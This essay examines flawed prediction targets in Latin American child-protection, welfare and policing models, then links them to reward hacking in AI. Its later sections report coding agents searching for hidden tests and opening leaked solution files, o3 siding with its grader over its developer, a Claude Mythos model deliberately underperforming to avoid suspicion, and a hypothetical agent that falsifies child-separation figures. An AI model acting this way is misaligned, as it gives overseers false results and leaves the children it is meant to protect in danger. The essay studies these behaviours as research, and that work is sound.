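A non-binding directive replaced the bidding terms, and ChileCompra updated it on 12 March 2026. OECD's *Public Procurement Directive No. 44/2026 for Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Projects* (2026) summarizes the directive's advice, which includes ethical, legal and technical assessments before a tender, and contract clauses for algorithmic audits. The right time to question a target is during the assessment before the tender. Chile bought the Child Alert model before writing guidelines for the offices that would use it, and following this advice might have exposed the problem. Aránguiz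 Villagrán recommends stronger contract terms, including access to source code and technical documents and no limit on the number of audits.

In ruling T-067 of 2025, Colombia's Constitutional Court upheld a citizen's request for the source code of CoronApp, the government's COVID-19 app, and treated algorithmic transparency as part of the right to public information. The ruling may help people who want the Sisbén formula, although the planning department could still argue that disclosure would invite fraud. A family with the formula could check its score but would not learn why the department chose to predict income or which alternatives it rejected.

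Chile's AI bill, introduced in May 2024, was still before Congress when Keith Norambuena (2026) described its four levels of risk in *Ética y Responsabilidad en la IA*. Systems that affect health, safety or fundamental rights would need risk assessments, data governance, transparency and human oversight. The bill would ban systems at the highest level, which includes "generic" social scoring, according to a document from the Poder Judicial de Chile. The Child Alert System would probably escape that ban because it scores children for a specific purpose, but it could well count as high-risk. Brazil's Senate passed a similar risk-based bill in December 2024 and sent it to the lower house, but it is unclear how far it has advanced since.

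A risk assessment under either bill could cover the prediction target, but it could also cover only privacy and security. A more useful rule would require the ministry to name the construct it wants to measure, list the labels it considered, and publish how the chosen label compares with a second outcome.

### Whether to repair these systems or refuse them

Some researchers think that better rules and tests miss the point. Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan argue in *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023) that governments and companies should not presume that they may use machine learning to predict people's futures and make decisions about them on that basis. They identify seven flaws that recur in such systems, and the Latin American cases illustrate most of them:

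- An accurate prediction may not lead to a good decision. Guatemala's list of likely dropouts added no measurable benefit to training teachers.
- The target differs from what officials care about, as separation differs from harm in Chile.
- The people scored differ from those in the training data, which would have happened if Salta had taken its city model to Wichí communities.
- Many social outcomes are hard to predict, with or without machine learning.
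- Errors fall unequally on different groups, and technical adjustments may not remove the cause. Correcting for reporting rates in Bogotá still left the wrong squares flagged within districts.
- People have little chance to contest a decision, as with Sisbén's secret formula.
- People change their behaviour or their answers to get a better score, which also happened with Sisbén.

Wang and colleagues consider these flaws hard to fix through redesign, so they put the burden of proof on whoever wants to use the system. Hansen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about child protection. They advise local governments not to use Decision Support or similar tools, and think that funding caseworkers is often a better solution.

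Defenders of prediction reply that an office without a model still has to choose whom to help, and may choose badly. Guatemala's teachers had missed most future dropouts, and influential residents had often decided where Montevideo's police patrolled. Danish authorities received 138,088 reports about children in 2019, and social workers in the pilot acknowledged that they could use help with the volume. The Danish developers said their model was faster than people and free of individual caseworkers' bias.

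This is a good reason to compare models with real officials instead of perfect ones, but it does not show that the models perform better. Montevideo's analysts did about as well as the software. The Danish model scored a child 1 when a social worker had scored the same child 9, and without an independent record of what happened to that child, nobody can tell which score was right.

There is also some evidence that a better label can repair a system. After Obermeyer and co-workers found racial bias in the American health care model, they worked with its manufacturer on a label that combined costs with health, and reported that this reduced the bias by 84 percent. This was possible because they had the patients' health records. Chile might manage something similar with hospital records of injuries, but officials in Salta had no record of the girls' later lives to use as a label.

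The case for refusal is therefore strongest for systems like Salta's, where the ministry had neither a valid label nor a stated action, and could have used counts by district to find where services were lacking. The case is weak for predicting school dropout, which a ministry can observe for every pupil and where a mistaken flag may only lead to extra attention from a teacher. The Child Alert System falls between these. Its supporters still need to show that the scores identify children in danger who are unknown to SENAME's successor, and that a visit helps them.

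In Chile, a local office that found the scores useless could not simply stop ranking families, because Law 21.430 requires a targeting instrument. The ministry might still be able to replace the model with a simpler instrument by changing the decree that regulates it.

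## What the cases teach about objectives for more capable systems

Developers of more capable AI systems also have to train them on a measurable substitute for what they want, such as whether a program passes a set of tests, and the substitute only partly matches their aim. This is the specification problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend.

Much of this training is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, a reward function scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Reward misspecification means the reward function scores some behaviour higher or lower than its designers would want. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, illustrates it with King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and lost his food, water and daughter.

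Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the stated objective but misses the aim behind it. Researchers usually call it reward hacking when the objective is a reward. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes it as cheating at a task instead of solving it in the intended way.

### Where the public systems had the same problem

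The closest resemblance is that developers in both settings choose targets for convenience. The builders of Chile's system focused on family separation because their models predicted it best. Developers train coding models on software tests for a similar reason. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) explains that this training scales well because it needs no human judgement. A developer gives the model an old version of a program and a description of a known fault, then rewards it if the repaired program passes hidden tests. Passing the tests is a reasonable sign of a correct repair, but a model can also pass by deleting the tests or writing code that recognizes the test inputs.

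Salta's problem was more basic because officials never finished defining their aim. They didn't state what action would follow a prediction, so nobody could tell which girls the model should identify. A company is in the same position if it tells an AI system to improve customer service without deciding whether it wants shorter calls or fewer repeat complaints.

Some of the checks in these cases also had the same flaw as the data. Montevideo's software and its police analysts agreed, but both relied on recorded robberies. Chile's developers tested their model mainly on the same kind of court orders they had trained it on. Developers of a coding model make the same mistake if they judge it only by tests that have the same weaknesses as the training tests.

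### A regression does not look for loopholes

These systems resemble more capable ones much less in what they do with a flawed signal. Chile's LASSO model was fitted to separations already on record, and no choice of weights could add or remove a court order in a child's file. The model could therefore copy a flaw in the label but not find and exploit a new one. Salta's model may have memorized near-copies in its test data, which looks a little like cheating, but an analyst had put them there by mistake.

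In Colombia, once local officials knew the Sisbén formula, people searched for ways to exploit it. This case of Goodhart's law shows how people respond to a measure when money and votes depend on it, but it doesn't show that statistical software will search for ways to exploit its own label.

Crime prediction is a partial exception, because its forecasts can change the data. But the software is not optimizing for higher figures, and the feedback loop depends on the police adding new records to the training data.

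We therefore can't use these cases to estimate how often a capable AI system will game its objective. They are better evidence of how easily the people who write objectives can substitute a convenient measure for an aim they haven't settled.

### What greater capability changes

A better predictor reproduces a flawed label more faithfully. In the diabetes example, the detection rate is 80 percent in the city and 40 percent in the village, and the threshold for a letter is 0.07. If half of the people at each level of risk live in each place, a weak model that can assess people's health but cannot infer where they live learns the average detection rate of 60 percent. A villager with a true risk of 15 percent then scores 0.15 × 0.60 = 0.09 and gets a letter.

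A stronger model infers from other variables that she lives in the village. It gives her a score of 0.06, as in the original example, and she gets no letter. The stronger model predicts the clinics' records more accurately, so it would do better in a test against those records.

Reinforcement learning creates a further problem because the system tries different actions and training reinforces those that score well. It can also make a check less effective. Hu and colleagues describe developers adding an automated monitor that flags cheating and lowers the reward for it. Monitors make errors, so training still rewards the cheating they miss, and a monitor that works well at the start may detect very little by the end. In Montevideo, by contrast, training a model on the police records did not widen the gaps in them.

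Hu and colleagues propose leaving the monitor's output out of the reward. When the monitor flags an attempt, their method confines what the model learns from it to a separate set of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and deletes them after training. In their experiments this prevented cheating, including some that the monitor had missed. The evidence comes from simple monitors and mostly small models. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Cloud, 2026), the accompanying paper, gives their sizes as 135 million to 8 billion parameters.

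### An agent told to reduce family separations

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running software or sending messages. It may therefore be able to change what its developers measure.

Suppose a regional child protection service gives an agent the objective of lowering the number of recorded family separations. The agent can schedule home visits, refer families to therapy, draft reports for the court and update case files. Leaving aside children whom a court removes by mistake, the number it has to lower is

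recorded separations = children in serious danger at home × share whom staff notice × share of those whom a court removes × share of removals recorded as separations

If 1,000 children are in serious danger, staff notice half of them, courts remove 60 percent of those and every removal goes on file, there are 300 recorded separations. The agent could reduce this to 200 by changing any one of the four factors:

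| What the agent does | What changes | Children made safe at home |
|---|---|---|
| Arranges help that makes homes safe | Children in danger: 1,000 to 667 | 333 |
| Schedules fewer home visits | Share noticed: 50% to 33% | 0 |
| Writes milder reports for the court | Share removed: 60% to 40% | 0 |
| Files removals under another heading | Share recorded: 100% to 67% | 0 |

All four actions score equally well. Making homes safe is by far the hardest, because it needs therapists and Chile's programmes have long waiting lists. The others need only a few changes to a calendar, a report or a database. Fewer visits or milder reports would leave another 100 children in dangerous homes. Changing the heading would leave their lives unchanged and make the figures false.

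Other actions would be harder to judge. The agent might persuade a grandmother to take a child in without a court order. This could be the best arrangement for the child, or it could be a separation that no judge supervises, and the count would fall either way. The agent could also postpone hearings until after the end of the year. Someone reading its log might notice nothing unusual, since postponed hearings and care by relatives are both common in child protection.

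An agent's permitted actions matter as much as its target. A second measure, such as injuries recorded by hospitals, would help only if the agent could not influence it. An agent that also wrote to clinics might discourage them from recording suspected abuse. The service could have other people interview a random sample of children, and it could stop the agent from editing case files. The agent could still write milder court reports, so a social worker should write those instead.

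A human manager paid a bonus for reducing separations could do most of these things, but an agent could do them in thousands of cases at once, possibly without any one employee seeing the pattern. The Child Alert System could not have done any of them, because it only ranked children.

### How current models behave on software tasks

Whether a real agent would take these shortcuts is an empirical question. The best evidence comes from programming, where researchers can record every command.

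Gui gave models 20 hard repairs in large open-source projects, including Linux. The fixes had already been published, but Gui blocked internet access and removed later versions from the projects' files. Eight models attempted each repair three times, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 as a baseline. Nearly all of the eight tried to find the answer by searching the project's history for later changes, looking for deleted data, or scanning the rest of the computer for a newer copy or the hidden tests. More models tended to try this on harder tasks. The only thing Gui counted from Claude Opus 4.8 was inspecting installed packages during one repair, which Gui considers ordinary work for that task.

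Some of this may not be cheating. The instructions Gui describes did not forbid looking for an existing fix, and a sensible programmer might check for one. Searching for hidden tests is harder to excuse. Gui thinks the models learned the habit in training environments that leaked the answers, but did not examine their training, so this is a guess.

Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, varied the instructions. They took 89 computer tasks and added a folder called "admin" with the solution and the tests in it. Software recorded whether an agent opened those files. The table gives the percentage of tasks in which each model did so:

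| Model | No warning | Warned of a possible vulnerability | Warned of a possible leak | Told not to open solutions or tests | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34 | 16 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31 | 17 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 23 | 12 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 45 | 25 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48 | 60 | 52 | 7 | 16 |

The figures for agents given no warning probably overstate deliberate cheating. Roth and colleagues say a notice in the folder indicated that agents should not explore it, but the text they print only explains what the files are for. In one case, Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read the tests and offered to redo the work without them.

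Exact instructions stopped most of the cheating, except by Gemini 3.1 Pro. But designers can give exact instructions only about loopholes they already know about. Roth and colleagues therefore regard the vague warning about a vulnerability as the most realistic condition. With that warning, the models opened the files in 12 to 60 percent of tasks. The software recorded only this kind of cheating, so the total could be higher.

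A model's cheating rate on one test does not reliably predict its rate on another. Roth and colleagues gave all of these models except Gemini a benchmark whose tests contradict the written instructions, and the models cheated on 78 to 100 percent of the impossible tasks. On a different benchmark, the models cheated at most 2 percent of the time. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which covers mostly older models, reports rates from 0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

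### Whether training teaches models to please the grader

A model that looks for leaked answers may only have a narrow habit. It would be more worrying if the model had learned to work out what its grader, the process that scores it, will reward, and to do that regardless of what its users or developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeker behaves like a model that shares the developers' aims.

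Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what a model believed. They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers. In one set, the grader rewards some behaviour f and the developer prefers the opposite. In the other set, these preferences are reversed. They then measured

grader gap = (rate of f when the grader wants f and the developer does not) − (rate of f when the developer wants f and the grader does not)

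A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader, and a negative gap means that it sides with the developer.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, before any safety training. For harmless choices of coding style, the gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during training, and the gaps between other authorities changed comparatively little.

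*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) also reports a test of honesty, in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish the task. A late version of the model broke the promise 87 percent of the time if the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9 percent if they said that it rewarded honesty, a gap of 78 points. For an earlier version, the rates were 40 and 24 percent, a gap of 16 points.

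To validate the method, they trained three models to please a known authority. On short programming tasks, the method identified the correct authority each time. The gap also rose from 33 to 86 points in a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to cheat. The gap changed much less in a second such model, which Redwood considered a weaker cheat.

This is good evidence that the late version of o3 gave more weight to its grader on these tasks, but it may not apply to the public version, which had gone through safety training. Besides changing beliefs about the grader, both sets of documents made the early version break its promise far less often, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty.

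The effect may not be general either. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a replication on the open model Olmo 3, compared versions from before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the effect. The two models and their training differ in many ways, so both results could be correct.

Researchers are also trying to explain when such traits should spread. Teun van der Weij and co-workers introduce a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). It is a mathematical description of the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses a related idea from evolutionary biology, the Price equation. In its simplest form, for attempts that training copies in proportion to their reward, the equation is

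change in the share of attempts with a trait = covariance of trait and reward ÷ average reward

Suppose 20 percent of a model's attempts target the tests and 90 percent of those succeed, while 60 percent of honest attempts succeed. The covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × (0.9 − 0.6) = 0.048 and the average reward is 0.66, so the share that targets the tests rises by about 7 points in one round, to 27 percent. After ten rounds it would be about 94 percent. Real training is more complicated, but in experiments with small language models the equation closely matched how traits spread. To spread, a trait only had to appear in some attempts and be correlated with what the researchers rewarded.

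Chile's regression similarly relied on SENAME records because they correlated with separation, whether or not they reflected danger to a child.

Variety in training may make reward-seeking more likely. If a developer trains a model on 50 kinds of task in equal amounts, a trick that works on only one kind earns a reward in at most 2 percent of the training, while working out what the grader rewards can help in all of it. *Physics of RL* derives this from a deliberately simple mathematical model, and van der Weij and co-workers' framework makes a similar prediction for a fixed amount of computing power. The simple model supports the argument as a hypothesis but can't show how strong the effect is in a large commercial system.

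If reward-seeking is common, audits become less reliable. A Chilean child's score did not depend on whether anyone was auditing the model, but a reward-seeker may behave well in an audit because it believes the auditor will reward honesty. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos model, which had gained unauthorized access to the correct answers and deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

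### Whether a capable model can infer what officials meant

One could reasonably object that only systems that cannot understand a request have these problems. A modern language model would infer that Midas still wanted to eat. If an official asked one to design a score for children at risk, it would probably flag separation as a poor measure of harm and suggest looking at hospital records. On this view, objectives can be less exact as models improve.

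The results from Roth and colleagues partly support this. Even a vague request not to exploit a vulnerability roughly halved cheating in four of the five models, which suggests that these models inferred much of what the researchers meant. If users can rely on that, they do not have to list every forbidden shortcut.

But a model can understand a request and still not follow it. In one example that Højmark and colleagues selected, a late version of o3 received a request for an odd number, along with a stray note that a grader rewarded even ones. It answered 4. In the study by Roth and colleagues, GLM-5.2 was told not to read the admin folder. It ran the programs in the folder and then reasoned that the ban might cover only reading them. Whether a model acts on people's intentions depends on its training, and developers still need a measurable signal to train it. A user's vague instruction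 may work only because somebody has already specified the training objective well.

Inferring an intention works only if there is one to infer, and in the public sector cases officials had often not settled what they wanted. Salta's government spoke of preventing teenage pregnancy without saying whether that included a wanted pregnancy at 19. President Piñera promised to find children in danger and also wanted to keep children out of care homes. These aims conflict when a child has a violent father and no relative who can take her in. Colombia changed its official measure of need from living standards to income between versions of Sisbén.

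A more intelligent model could not find the official answer to these questions, because there wasn't one. If it chose an answer itself, it would be deciding which families get help, without any minister having to defend the choice. Its choice might also depend on whose intentions it considered, since a governor, a nurse and a 15-year-old girl could each mean something different by preventing pregnancy.

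A capable model could still help by describing ten difficult cases to the ministry, such as the child with the violent father, and asking which outcome officials would prefer in each. This would probably have exposed the gap in Salta's plan within an hour. However, Salta's ministry did not act on a similar request from outside researchers. An agent might get no reply either, so its instructions should specify which actions it must not take until somebody answers.
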